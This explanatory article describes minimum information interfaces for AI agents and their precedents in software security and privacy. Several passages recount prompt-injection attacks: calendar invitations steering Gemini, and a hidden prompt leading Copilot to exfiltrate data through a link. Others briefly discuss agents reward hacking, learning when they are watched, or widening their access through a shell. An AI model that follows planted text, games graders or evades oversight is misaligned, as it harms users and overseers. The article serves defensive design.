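# Minimum information interfaces for AI agents

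## What a minimum information interface is and why an AI agent might be given one

A minimum information interface is a connection between two pieces of software in which the caller, the side making the request, declares in advance what it will use and receives nothing else. A component that the caller does not control reads whatever data it needs to compute the answer, then returns only the answer. The name is descriptive and is not an established term. The parts come from software engineering, computer security and privacy research, each of which has its own vocabulary.

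The middle step matters most because a separate component reads the data, so the caller's declaration of what it needs limits what it can receive. If the caller fetched all the data itself and discarded what it did not need, it would still have seen everything, and its declaration would only be a promise.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step until the task is done. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the field in nearly these terms. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as a calendar lookup, a file read or a shell command. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a function that adds two numbers. The software around the model adds each result to the model's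 context, which is all the text it can currently read. Any information about the environment that enters the context is called an observation.

Someone always decides what an AI agent observes, even if nobody thinks of it as a decision. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which agents run a business, the model sees its environment only through tool descriptions and tool replies. The routine that opens each simulated day assembles 17 fields, but at most three reach the agent: the date, the day number and the news. The test's designers chose which fields to pass on. A minimum information interface bases this choice on what the caller has declared for the task at hand.

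The model also has no reliable way to tell the user's instructions apart from material fetched by a tool, because both arrive in its context as text. Ordinary programs mostly lack this weakness. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits it by planting text in an email, a web page or a calendar invitation, which the agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction.

### Four versions of a calendar tool

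Suppose an assistant must find one hour with Dana between 1:00 and 5:00 on Thursday afternoon. Dana's calendar has two entries then, a budget review from 1:00 to 2:00 and a cardiology appointment from 2:30 to 3:30. A programmer could build the calendar tool in at least four ways.

| Version of the tool | What the assistant receives | What it learns about Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Full entries | Titles, places, attendees, notes and times | Everything in the calendar for that afternoon, including the appointment and its nature |
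| Start and end times only | Busy 1:00–2:00 and 2:30–3:30 | The shape of the afternoon, without reasons |
| Yes or no per slot | "Yes" to a question about 4:00–5:00 | Whether that hour is free |
| Booking service | "Booked" | That a suitable hour existed |

The full-entry version lets the assistant read about the cardiology appointment and relies on the assistant not to disclose it. Returning only times removes every field in which another person can write free text, which matters as much for preventing prompt injection as for protecting privacy. The yes-or-no version gives even less detail, since a "no" for 2:00–3:00 does not show that Dana is free from 2:00 to 2:30. But an assistant that asks about every half hour can rebuild the list of busy times, so how much information each version reveals depends on how often the assistant may ask.

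The assistant learns least with the booking service, but the service needs both the user's and Dana's free times, and permission to write in both calendars. People must now trust the service with knowledge and power that the assistant would otherwise have. The assistant also cannot suggest that Dana move the budget review, because it does not know the review exists.

The minimum depends on the declared need. A yes or no is enough to answer "Is Dana free at four?", but arranging a meeting among five busy people may require at least the start and end times.

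Researchers have built tests around almost the same situation. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) has an agent schedule a job interview from a calendar that also contains medical and legal appointments, and counts only the free slots as appropriate to share. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) separate the fact a scheduler needs (an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11) from the medical reason for it.

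### Reasons for limiting what an agent observes

Privacy is the most familiar reason to limit what an agent sees. *CAPED* (2026), drawing on the earlier AgentDAM benchmark, states the principle of data minimization, under which agents should process private information only when a task-relevant purpose requires it. *Minim* (2026) calls the opposite condition "Semantic Over-Privileged Observation" and applies a need-to-know rule to the structured screen description an agent receives.

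Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of giving an agent access to less data. Each of their 265 workplace scenarios contains facts that a task requires and facts that should play no part in it. A single agent that could read everything surfaced 36.8% of the inappropriate facts, averaged over eight recent models, despite a strong instruction to protect privacy. The average fell to 19.0% when each user had a separate agent that saw only that user's data and had to ask the others for the rest. This improvement came partly from agents sharing less information of every kind, and the share of required facts they gathered also fell, from about 96% to about 57%. Dividing data by owner is also less precise than a declaration, which would let the required facts through.

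A narrower view also gives hostile text fewer ways to reach the agent. For *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers put malicious instructions in the title of a meeting invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered its context and led it to produce spam, phishing and toxic content. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes a related flaw, since mitigated, in which the planted text was in the invitation's description. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the attack could leak summaries of the victim's private meetings through a new calendar event. A tool that returned only start and end times would have passed on neither the title nor the description, but it also couldn't have told users what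 their next events were. The protection is therefore strong only for tasks that don't need free text.

Information in the context can also reach third parties. *ToolMinimize* (2026) notes that one request may set off 5 to 20 tool calls, and that each tool's operator is a separate party with its own data policies. An assistant that has read Dana's full calendar might search for a meeting room "after Dana's cardiology appointment" and reveal the appointment to a room-booking company. If the model runs on a remote server, the calendar entry has left the organization before the agent produces any output.

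Two further reasons for limiting what an agent can see have little to do with confidentiality. The first is to prevent a form of what researchers call reward hacking. Developers often train and test agents on tasks that a program grades automatically, and an agent that can read the expected answers or the grading code can earn a high score without doing the work. Hiding those files from the agent prevents this. The second reason is to keep the agent from learning how people oversee it. An agent that knows which actions set off an alarm, or when somebody will next read its logs, could behave well only where misbehavior would be noticed. Even a calendar entry such as "review assistant logs, Friday 10:00" can reveal this. How often agents would use such knowledge this way is a separate question. Christodorescu and colleagues raise the concern in a single remark, that agents prone to reward hacking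 may try to evade a security policy.

### Careless, misled and hostile callers

How much protection the interface gives depends on why the agent calling it might disclose too much. A careless agent includes more information than it should, though it has no bad aim and faces no attacker. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday requests in a simulated workspace of messages, calendars, to-do lists and other applications. Twelve of them leaked something inappropriate in more than half of the 117 scenarios. In one case, an agent disclosed medical information during a calendar action that failed. A search procedure had selected scenarios likely to cause leaks, so the figures are better for ranking agents than for estimating how often a deployed agent will leak information.

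Gupta and colleagues found that such leaks mostly involve private details attached to facts the task needs. When GPT-5.6 Sol read everything, it revealed these details 35.7% of the time, but revealed personal facts unrelated to the task only 0.2% of the time. The reason for Dana's appointment is this kind of detail, because it comes in the same record as the busy hour the assistant needs. Splitting the record beforehand, so that the model sees only the busy hour, prevents the leak. Violations dropped substantially when Gupta and colleagues supplied cleaned versions of the facts together with privacy cues, though they call this an idealized condition, because someone must already know which facts the task needs and in what form.

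Telling an agent to be careful is easier than limiting the information it receives, and a good instruction can prevent many of the leaks a careless caller would cause. Goel and Gurevych tried three such instructions on three models. In the runs where the agent attempted the task, leakage fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents included the required information more often than before. Roughly one attempt in six still leaked, whereas an assistant that received only "yes" could not mention the appointment because it never learned about it.

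An instruction is a much weaker defense once injected text has misled the agent, since the attacker is also giving instructions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat this as a case of the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. They point out that an inbox is both something the agent is allowed to read and a source of hostile instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues recount how an attacker could send a message with a hidden prompt to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant searched for private data and encoded it in a harmless-looking link, and clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. A minimum information interface would let in less hostile text, and an agent that was still taken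 over could find only what the declaration allows. The second benefit requires that the declaration be in place before the agent reads the message and that the agent be unable to widen it on its own, particularly as nobody can take back information once the agent has read it.

An agent that works against its operator is harder to contain. If it is pursuing an aim the operator would reject, its declaration is no evidence of what it needs. It can over-ask, requesting more than the task requires, or ask many small questions and combine the answers. The operator then has to rely on the component that computes the answers, whoever approves the declaration, and a record of requests that people can inspect, all of which are outside the agent's control. None of this works if the agent also has a broader tool that can reach the same data. For example, an agent with a yes-or-no calendar tool and an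 unrestricted shell may be able to open the calendar file directly. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents typically have uniform access to all their tools, whether or not the current task calls for them.

### Information hiding and least privilege

A minimum information interface combines two ideas from the 1970s. One is information hiding, a criterion for dividing a program into modules that Parnas described in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He compared two designs for a small indexing program. In the first, each processing step had its own module, and every module relied on the same layout of the text in memory, so changing that layout meant changing all of them. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the others, so the same change affected only one module. Parnas wrote that each interface should reveal "as little as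 possible about its inner workings".

Parnas hid a module's design, which is close to a minimum information interface but doesn't limit the data a caller can get. His line-storage module conceals how it stores the text but returns any character of any word of any line to any module that requests it. In the online store example from the modern textbook chapter *Information Hiding*, the improved design conceals which payment company the store uses, but complete order and payment records still pass through the interface. A calendar tool could fully meet Parnas's standard by concealing how it stores entries, and still return the whole of Dana's Thursday. Parnas wanted software that is easy to change, and a caller's knowledge of the data doesn't interfere with that.

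*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege among its eight design principles. This is the rule that a program or user should hold only the permissions its job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, and the paper cites the military "need-to-know" rule as an example. But a permission usually covers a whole object. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a protected collection of information to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. Similarly, an agent with permission to read Dana's calendar can read every entry in it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe access control as a "gate" that decides only yes or no.

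Least privilege also assumes that someone knows what the job requires. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that an agent chooses among plans that need different resources. An agent arranging a meeting with Dana could use the calendar, or it could write to Dana and ask, which requires no calendar access.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a mechanism much closer to the interface, called a protected subsystem. It is a set of programs that has sole access to certain data and that other programs can call only at fixed entry points. In one of their examples, the owner of a file lets callers obtain only the average of its values. This provides the second and third steps, a component outside the caller's control and a reply limited to the answer. However, the owner decides in advance which questions are available, and callers don't have to state what a particular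 task needs. The closest the paper comes to a declaration is its glossary entry for "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the need is real.

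## Software that already makes callers declare what they will read

Several widely used kinds of software have the caller declare what it wants or will do, which Saltzer and Schroeder's protected subsystem does not. A web application lists the fields it wants from a server, a program on the OpenBSD operating system lists the operations it will perform, a website lists the details it wants about a visitor's device, and a business lists the identity data it will request from customers. The list is a real limit in some of these systems and closer to a simple request in others, depending on who writes it, when it becomes fixed, who checks that the need is real, and what happens when the caller asks for too much.

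### Field selection and registered queries

Web services often return whole records when the caller needs only a small part. In *Wish List*, a design from the Microservice API Patterns catalogue for web interfaces, the caller adds a list of field names to its request and the server returns only those fields. The catalogue's example is a fictitious insurance company. Without a list, its service answers a request about one customer with the name, birthday, address, phone number, history of moves and a contact log that rates the customer's priority as "gold". When the caller names three fields, the service returns only the customer number, birthday and postal code. Google Calendar, Microsoft Graph and many other public interfaces offer some version of this design.

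An assistant looking for a free hour on Dana's Thursday could therefore request only start and end times. But the assistant chooses which fields to list, and its next request can include the title, attendees and notes. The server has nothing to check the list against. The caller's ordinary permission to open the calendar determines what it may read, and the list only determines which fields the server returns. Google's version accepts wildcards, so a caller can request many fields without naming each one.

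Declaring is often optional as well. Interface Refactoring's *Add Wish List* (2023), a guide to adding the feature to an existing service, recommends an optional list if older clients must keep working, though those clients will still request the complete record. Returning a minimal reply by default forces callers to state what they want but may break old software. A list can also make the reply larger. In the guide's example, a request for an insurance policy normally returns only a customer number, but adding "customer" to the request also returns the person's name, birthday, address and phone number. The guide therefore reminds programmers that they may need to adjust their authorization checks. This isn't really a defect, since the pattern exists mainly to avoid preparing and sending data that nobody uses.

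GraphQL, a query language for web services, requires every query to list the fields to return. On an open server, however, any client can request any field the server offers, so a compulsory list limits the caller no more than an optional one would.

A GraphQL server can refuse queries that programmers have not registered in advance, a technique called "trusted documents" (a document is the text of a query). Programmers write the queries while they build the application, and a build tool sends each one to a list on the server, where it gets an identifier, usually a hash (a short code computed from the text). The running application sends only the identifier, and the server looks up the query and executes it. Under the rules in GraphQL's *Trusted documents (allowlist)*, the server rejects any request with a missing or unknown identifier. A programmer who wants another field therefore has to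 publish a new query, and GraphQL's *Trusted documents* recommends code review and automated checks at this point. Colleagues can then ask why the application needs a field such as a user's birthday, although the guidance is more concerned with malicious and resource-intensive queries than with unnecessary data.

Whether the list is really closed depends on how the operator sets up the server. In ChilliCream's *First-Party API*, a guide to one GraphQL product, the ordinary query address exists only during development. In production, the server accepts only registered identifiers and skips the part of the request where new query text would go. Automatic persisted queries look similar but give no such protection. The client again sends a hash. If the server doesn't recognize it, the client sends the full query text and the server stores it for next time, as Cursa's *Persisted Queries and Operational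 Controls for Safer Production Traffic* explains. This technique is meant to save bandwidth, and a caller can register any query by sending it.

A registered query fixes which fields the server returns, but the caller usually still chooses which record to look up. A caller could use an approved query for one customer's postal code to fetch every customer's, one at a time, unless the server also checks which customers the caller may see. Registering queries also suits only some services. GraphQL.js' *Going to Production* recommends it to companies whose interface serves only their own websites and apps, and advises against it for public interfaces that take queries from outsiders. GraphQL explains that nobody can know those queries in advance.

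### Pledge and unveil

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers emphasize security. Its programs can restrict themselves with two calls, pledge for kinds of operation and unveil for files. The current manual page, *pledge(2)*, lists about three dozen groups of operations that a program can request from the operating system, such as reading files, using the network and starting other programs. The program names the groups it will need. After that, the kernel, the core of the operating system, kills the process if it attempts most operations outside those groups. The program can call pledge again to give up more groups, but it can't get them back.

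The manual page Fresh (2021), in *OpenBSD::Pledge*, illustrates this with a few lines in the programming language Perl. The program prints every line of the system's dictionary file that contains the word "pledge":

1. It pledges "rpath", the group that covers opening files for reading. Perl automatically adds a basic group that covers, among other things, reading from files that are already open.
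2. It opens the dictionary file.
3. It calls pledge again with an empty list, which gives up "rpath" and leaves only the basic group.
4. It reads the open file, prints the matching lines and closes the file.

After the third step, the program can still read the dictionary but cannot open any other file. If someone had tampered with the dictionary so that reading it gave an attacker control of the program, the attacker's code would be under the same restriction, and trying to open the user's mail would end the process. This protection depends on the program giving up its access before it reads any content. Between the first and third steps, though, the program could have opened any file its user may read, because "rpath" does not name a particular path.

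Unveil closes that gap. In the matching example from *OpenBSD::Unveil* (Fresh, 2019), the program names the dictionary file with read permission, calls unveil again with no arguments to lock the list, and only then opens the file. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, the first call hides the entire file system except for the named path. Unlike with pledge, the first declaration is not final. An OpenBSD presentation notes that later calls can expose more of the file system until the program locks the list.

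A program that tries to open an undeclared path gets an error meaning that the file does not exist. If it declared the path but not the operation, such as writing to a file it declared read-only, it gets a permission error. The first error conceals even the names of hidden files, but OpenBSD warns that programs can "misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear". An AI agent that received this error might conclude that someone had deleted the file and try to recreate it. OpenBSD suggests that it is often easier to unveil whole directories, but a declared directory normally includes everything beneath it, so this encourages developers to request more access than their programs need.

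The developer who writes the program also writes the declaration, and the kernel enforces it without anyone checking that the program needs what it declares. That is reasonable for an honest program that an attacker might later take over, which is the main case these calls address, but it doesn't stop a developer from pledging every group out of laziness.

The restriction can also lapse when one program starts another. The new program starts without a pledge unless its parent has set a separate list for its children, and it never inherits unveils. This is a serious gap for an agent with a shell, because many of the commands it runs are new programs. OpenBSD also has a milder mode, in which a forbidden operation returns an error and the process keeps running. In that mode, a call that tries to widen the pledge reports success but changes nothing.

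To write the declaration, a developer needs "at least some study and understanding of the interfaces called", according to an earlier version of OpenBSD's *pledge* manual. The developer can do this study once, since the dictionary program does the same thing every time it runs.

### Client hints in web browsers

Client hints are details about a browser and its device that a website has to request by name. The website is the caller, and the browser holds the data. Since the 1990s browsers have sent every site a user-agent string, which describes the browser, the operating system and often the device. Sites use it to adapt their pages, but trackers can combine it with other details, such as installed fonts and screen size, to recognize a device without storing anything on it. This is called fingerprinting. Between 2021 and 2023 Google shortened the string in Chrome and moved the details it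 removed into client hints.

*RFC 8942*, an experimental internet specification by Grigorik and Weiss, describes how sites request hints from browsers. In a header in its first reply, the site lists the hints it is asking for, and the browser attaches them to its later requests. Chrome sends a few coarse details to every site, such as the browser's name and whether the device is mobile. It sends more identifying ones, such as the phone model and the exact version of the operating system, only to sites that request them. A site can replace its list at any time. It should not request hints that it won't use to adapt its content, but the protocol doesn't check this. Grigorik and Weiss expected the main benefit to be that browsers and researchers can see which sites collect a detail, because sites must ask for it. They also warned that browsers would need further policies to prevent abuse.

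MDN's *User-Agent Client Hints API* describes a model in which the server requests information and the browser decides what to return. But *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, 2026) reports that Chrome grants every request for more hints. Google proposed a "Privacy Budget" to cap how much identifying information a site could gather, but later dropped it.

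In *Unveiling the Impact of User-Agent Reduction and Client Hints*, Senol and Acar (2023) measured how websites responded. In June 2023 they sent an automated browser to the home pages of the 100,000 most popular sites, of which about 90,000 loaded. Only 1.3% of the sites requested detailed hints through the header, and 0.4% passed that right on to other companies. But in Chrome, any script on a page, including one from an outside company, can also read the same details with a function call, without the site's permission. Scripts did this on 59.2% of the sites, and tracking and advertising scripts made 93.8% of the calls. On most of the sites where scripts read the hints, trackers then sent the values to a remote server.

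Senol and Acar also found that scripts requested the device model on 52,270 sites. On 50,132 sites, scripts requested whether a 32-bit browser was running on 64-bit Windows, which very few pages can need to know. The scripts making this second request came from 80 web domains, compared with 970 for the device model. A small number of widely used scripts seem to request nearly all the available details wherever they run, as one would expect when nothing discourages them from requesting more. Senol and Acar could not determine from the crawl what each company did with the answers.

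In *A Privacy Measure Turned Upside Down?*, Wiefling, Hönscheid and Lo Iacono (2024) looked only at the header route, but on login pages, which most crawls miss. They visited about 327,000 of these pages roughly monthly from August 2022 to December 2023. Few sites used hints, but outside companies collected them on 18.1% of the 1,000 most popular sites, and about half of these companies were known trackers. This share is much higher than Senol and Acar's header figures, probably because it covers only the most popular sites and counts requests by outside companies. Login pages that used hints also tended to request more of them than the same sites' start pages. Some of this may be legitimate, since a service can compare device details with earlier logins to spot a stolen password. Wiefling and colleagues found that none of the browsers that supported hints let users limit the requests.

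The most recent figures come from Chrome users who have telemetry turned on. Beugin and colleagues used this data and found client hints in use on 62% of page loads in the first quarter of 2026. In a separate crawl, the most common scripts using the hints belonged to Google, Meta and Microsoft, and were mostly for tracking, advertising and analytics, with some for blocking bots. They also cite an earlier experiment in which changing the user-agent information made no visible difference to web pages, which suggests that sites have little need for it to adapt their content. They conclude that companies are abusing the hints for fingerprinting. That may not be true of all this traffic, because Senol and Acar found that only 12.5% of the fingerprinting scripts they identified read the detailed hints. The evidence that many sites request more information than they need is stronger than the evidence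 that they use it for any particular purpose.

The design did stop sites from receiving the finer details automatically, and it lets researchers count who requests them. To limit what sites could learn, Chrome would have had to refuse some requests, and for a time it may not have been free to do so. Senol and Acar point out that Google had promised the UK's competition authority to keep all the old information available through hints until Chrome stopped supporting third-party cookies. Chrome kept the cookies, and the authority released Google from its commitments in October 2025.

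### Digital identity wallets

A digital identity wallet is an app that stores official identity data and certificates and lets its holder disclose individual items, called attributes. An online wine shop could ask for proof that a customer is over 18 without learning their name or date of birth. Under the EU's scheme, the shop must first register what it will ask for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) sets out the registration rules, which apply from 24 December 2026.

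For each intended use, the service gives a national register a machine-readable list of the data it will request and a description of how it will use them. A bank could have one list for opening an account and a shorter one for logging in. The register is public, and the service must keep its entry up to date. Because each declaration is tied to a stated purpose, it comes closer than the other precedents to listing what a caller needs for the task.

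The registrar, a body that the Member State designates to run the register, verifies the service's identity, its legal entitlements and the accuracy of what it has submitted, automatically where possible. The Regulation does not list a test of whether the service needs each attribute, but a registrar may later act against a service that has not properly minimized its list of attributes. The wallet's user provides another check. Under an older version of the technical requirements for the EU Digital Identity Wallet, the wallet must tell the user who is asking and for which attributes, though a customer in the middle of a purchase is not especially well placed to judge whether the shop needs them.

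Services may not ask for anything beyond what they registered, a rule the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) restated in April 2026 in comments on a draft amendment (EDPS, 2026). What happens when a service asks for more depends partly on the country, because Member States may choose whether to arrange for registration certificates, which are signed files listing what a service has registered. Where they do, the wallet must inform its user when a request goes beyond the certificate, but the Regulation doesn't require the wallet to block the request. Before the Commission adopted the rules, the EDPS had suggested automated detection and blocking (EDPS, 2025).

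The registrar may also suspend or cancel the registration of a service that asks for too much, after weighing the harm to users against the disruption this would cause. It must do so if a supervisory body requests it. The penalty is severe because the service loses the certificate it uses to identify itself to wallets. But it comes after the excessive request, when some users may already have agreed, and in most cases the registrar can choose not to impose it.

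Where a country issues no registration certificates, a wallet may be unable to give even the warning. The digital rights group epicenter.works argues in *Amendments* that the wallet then cannot easily tell whether a request matches the registration. In an earlier submission, the group objected that the Commission had made the certificates mandatory in its second draft and then optional again. A wallet could look the service up, since the registers must answer automated queries from anyone, but this Regulation does not oblige wallet makers to do that. The rules have not yet taken effect, so there is no record of how registrars will use their powers.

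### Binding declarations and fixed programs

The declarations that worked had an enforcer outside the caller's control that automatically refused undeclared requests. The OpenBSD kernel and GraphQL servers that accept only registered queries both do this. Chrome is also outside the website's control, but it grants every request, so it doesn't limit what the website can read. The list must also be final before the caller reads anything that could change its behavior, and a caller that declares nothing must receive nothing. An optional Wish List meets neither requirement.

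A second route to the same data can make these restrictions ineffective, as script calls did for client hints. Starting a program without a pledge gets around them in a similar way.

Enforcing a declaration is separate from checking whether the caller needs everything it declares. Pledge binds a program tightly to its list, but nobody reviews the list. The wallet rules provide for some review but have weaker enforcement. Because a binding declaration can still be far too broad, an interface for an agent that might ask for too much needs both enforcement and some check on the size of the request.

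The strictest precedents are hard to apply to agents because they assume a fixed program. A developer can pledge what a program will do because the code determines it, and a company can register its queries because its engineers wrote them before release. A wallet registration assumes less, only that the operator knows the service's purposes and the data each one requires. Wish Lists and client hints assume almost nothing about the caller, so they would be easy to give to an agent but would not limit it.

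An agent chooses its next step after reading the last result, so much of what it will need is unknown when it starts. In this it resembles the outside developers for whom GraphQL rules out registered queries. A company could still register a fixed menu of queries for the agent to choose from, which would keep it away from data that none of its tasks require. But the menu has to serve every task, so an assistant that needs only Dana's free hours could still pick the query that returns titles, which is there for another task. Narrowing the menu to each task requires a new declaration every time, perhaps in ordinary language, as in coding tools that take a stated question along with a request. It also requires a rule for extending that declaration later. Researchers have begun to design such rules for agents, whereas pledge forbids extensions outright.

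| Precedent | Who declares | When the declaration becomes fixed | Who checks the need | What happens on an excessive request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish List or open GraphQL server | The calling program, in each request | Never; the next request can differ | Nobody | The server returns any field the caller has permission to read |
| Registered GraphQL queries | The application's programmers | When they publish the query, before the application runs | Colleagues, if they review the code | The server rejects the request |
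| Pledge | The program's developer, in the code | At each call; later calls can only narrow it | Nobody | The kernel usually kills the process |
| Unveil | The program's developer, in the code | When the program locks the list | Nobody | The kernel returns an error, usually that the file does not exist |
| Client hints | The website by header, or any script on the page | Never; the site can replace its list and scripts can ask again | Nobody | Chrome grants it |
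| EU identity wallet | The service, for each intended use | At registration, though the service can update it | The registrar, mostly afterwards, and the holder | The wallet warns the holder where certificates exist; the registrar may suspend the service |

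## How much an answer reveals

A binding declaration settles which questions a caller may ask, but a permitted answer can still give away more than its wording suggests. Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measure how much. They imagine a reader who gets one try at guessing a secret, and they compare the reader's chances before and after a reply. A reply that doubles the chance of a correct guess leaks one bit, and one that quadruples it leaks two. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, gives a definition of this "min-entropy leakage" that amounts to:

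leakage in bits = log2 (chance of a correct guess after the reply ÷ chance before it)

The reader's chance of guessing correctly after the reply is an average over every reply the reader might receive. A tool that can give m different replies leaks at most log2(m) bits, whatever the reader believed beforehand. To see why, suppose the reader prepares one guess for each possible reply. Before the reply, none of these guesses was more likely to be right than the reader's single best guess, so having m of them multiplies the chance of success by at most m.

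Suppose Dana's working week has 40 one-hour slots, each free or busy, and the assistant knows nothing about them. There are 2^40 possible patterns, about 1.1 trillion, so the assistant has a one in 1.1 trillion chance of guessing the right one. A tool that returns the whole free-or-busy map raises that chance to 1, so it reveals 40 bits. A yes or no about one slot at most doubles the chance, so it reveals at most 1 bit. The same calculation gives an upper limit for other replies.

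| Reply about Dana's week | Possible replies | Most it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one named hour is free | 2 | 1 bit |
| The first free hour among five, or "none" | 6 | about 2.6 bits |
| Free or busy for each of five hours | 32 | 5 bits |
| Free or busy for all 40 hours | 2^40 | 40 bits |
| A meeting title of 50 lower-case letters and spaces | 27^50 | about 238 bits |

The "first free hour" reply suits the scheduling task well because it gives the assistant a time to book with about half the bits of a five-hour map. The reply reveals whether one hour is free if the answer is "the first", three hours if it is "the third", and all five if it is "none". Free text can carry far more information, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) treats its capacity as unbounded.

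The ceiling depends on every reply the tool could give, including rare ones. Mestel describes an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which a system reveals the whole secret one time in eight. If the secret is a cryptographic key, an attacker could guess it one time in eight. Yet by an older measure, which averages the bits leaked, the system looks largely secure because seven-eighths of the uncertainty remains. For Dana's 40 slots, the older measure would give a leak of 5 bits, while min-entropy leakage would be about 37 bits. A calendar tool that normally answers yes or no, but sometimes pastes the whole calendar into an error message, has the same flaw.

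### Repeated questions

An assistant that asks k questions, each with m possible replies, can see at most m^k different sequences of replies. The whole conversation can therefore reveal at most k times log2(m) bits, even if the assistant chooses each question after reading the last answer. Mestel proved that the most a tool without any randomness can leak is exactly the logarithm of the largest number of reply sequences a caller could see with any single way of asking.

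Forty yes-or-no questions, one per slot, are enough to reconstruct the full map of Dana's week. Each answer stays within a limit of 1 bit per call, so that limit protects very little unless the operator also limits the total. A limit of ten questions would leave about a billion possible patterns for the week. But those ten questions could also reveal all eight hours of Dana's Thursday, so an operator who wants to protect a particular day needs a separate limit for that day.

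The budget also has to cover all answers drawn from the same data, across conversations and agents. If each conversation had its own budget, the assistant could get a new one by starting another conversation, and if each agent had its own, several agents could pool their answers. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies this second case with synthetic groups of agents, in which no single agent reveals anything sensitive but someone who combines their answers can infer sensitive information. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls such leaks "composition" and judges that controls on individual steps address them less than any other kind.

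Some ways of querying a system leak information far more slowly than others. Mestel showed that if a system has no randomness and a finite number of internal states, its total leakage grows either in proportion to how long it runs, which he considers dangerous, or only with the logarithm of that time, which he considers safe. Checking Dana's calendar every hour is the dangerous kind and leaks up to 40 bits in a week. A tool that sends a single notification at Dana's first free hour has only 41 possible outcomes, counting "never", so it leaks at most 5.4 bits over the same week.

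*L3M* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, applies the ceiling by recording an upper bound on the information in each message, such as its length in bytes after encoding. By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about where the data came from, so the agent can never leak more about a secret than it took in. The bound is lowest when the message is a choice. If a component picks one option from a menu of N, at most log2(N) bits leave the private side, however much the component has read.

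This bound holds only if the side receiving the choice already understands the options, as it would with five proposed meeting times. If the private component writes the options itself and one of them says "after the cardiology appointment", the full text of the options counts as information revealed. The bound also fails if any message isn't counted, much as script calls undermined the header in client hints.

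### Bits and harm

An answer that reveals few bits can still do a lot of harm. "Is Dana free at four?" and "Is Dana seeing a cardiologist?" each have two possible answers, so either answer reveals at most 1 bit. The answer to the sensitive question can even reveal less than the other. Suppose 4% of employees are seeing a cardiologist. Before asking, a reader who guesses "no" is right 96% of the time. The answer makes the reader right every time, an improvement of only 0.06 bits. But if Dana is one of the 4%, the reader goes from thinking there is a 4% chance that she is seeing a cardiologist to being certain of it.

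*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) lets the analyst specify how much each guess is worth to the reader. A reader may benefit from guessing only part of a secret, a value close to it, or some property of it, such as whether any of Dana's appointments are medical. Mestel cites the "miracle" theorem, under which leakage cannot exceed the min-entropy ceiling if the analyst's values are all between 0 and 1.

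That makes log2(m) a very robust limit, but it limits a ratio. A 1-bit reply can at most double the reader's expected gain, and the theorem doesn't determine how much this would hurt Dana. Somebody still has to decide which facts are sensitive. Counting bits also can't identify one best interface, since a task may have several smallest sets of permissions.

### Refusals, errors and response times

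A yes-or-no tool that sometimes refuses to answer has three possible replies, so the most that one reply can reveal rises from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. If the tool refuses only for appointments that Dana has marked private, each refusal reveals that a private appointment exists.

Database researchers worked on this problem before AI agents existed. They designed auditors, programs that refuse any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose a protected value. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, presents two examples by Kobbi Nissim in which the refusals themselves expose the data. In one, a database holds three secret numbers. The questioner asks for their sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. If the largest were 7, for example, the questioner couldn't tell which number it was or what the other two were, so the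 auditor would have answered. An answer would expose the numbers only if all three were 5, so the questioner can infer from the refusal that they are.

In the other example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers. The questioner concludes that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99, since the auditor could safely have given the sum of any other pair. The auditor then reveals that the second and third numbers add up to 50. The second therefore cannot be 99 or more, so the first two must lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50. The auditor failed because it kept track of its answers but not its refusals.

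A "simulatable" auditor avoids this by deciding from the questions and the earlier answers, without looking at the data behind the new answer. The questioner could have predicted the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new. But the auditor refuses more often. After giving a sum of 15, it would have to refuse the question about the largest number whatever the three numbers were, because they might all be 5.

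*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies the same idea to a cumulative limit. The system keeps a running estimate of what the questioner believes, such as a probability for each possible age of a user. It refuses a question if, for any age the user might have, a truthful answer would raise the probability of that age above a threshold such as 0.15. If it checked only the user's true age, a refusal would reveal that age whenever no other age would pass the threshold. An operator could use such a rule for an agent, but would need a reasonable estimate of what the agent already knows.

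Error messages need the same care. A server that replies "forbidden" confirms that the requested item exists. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that GitHub answers improperly authenticated requests for private code repositories with "not found" to avoid confirming that the repositories exist. OpenBSD's unveil does much the same for undeclared files.

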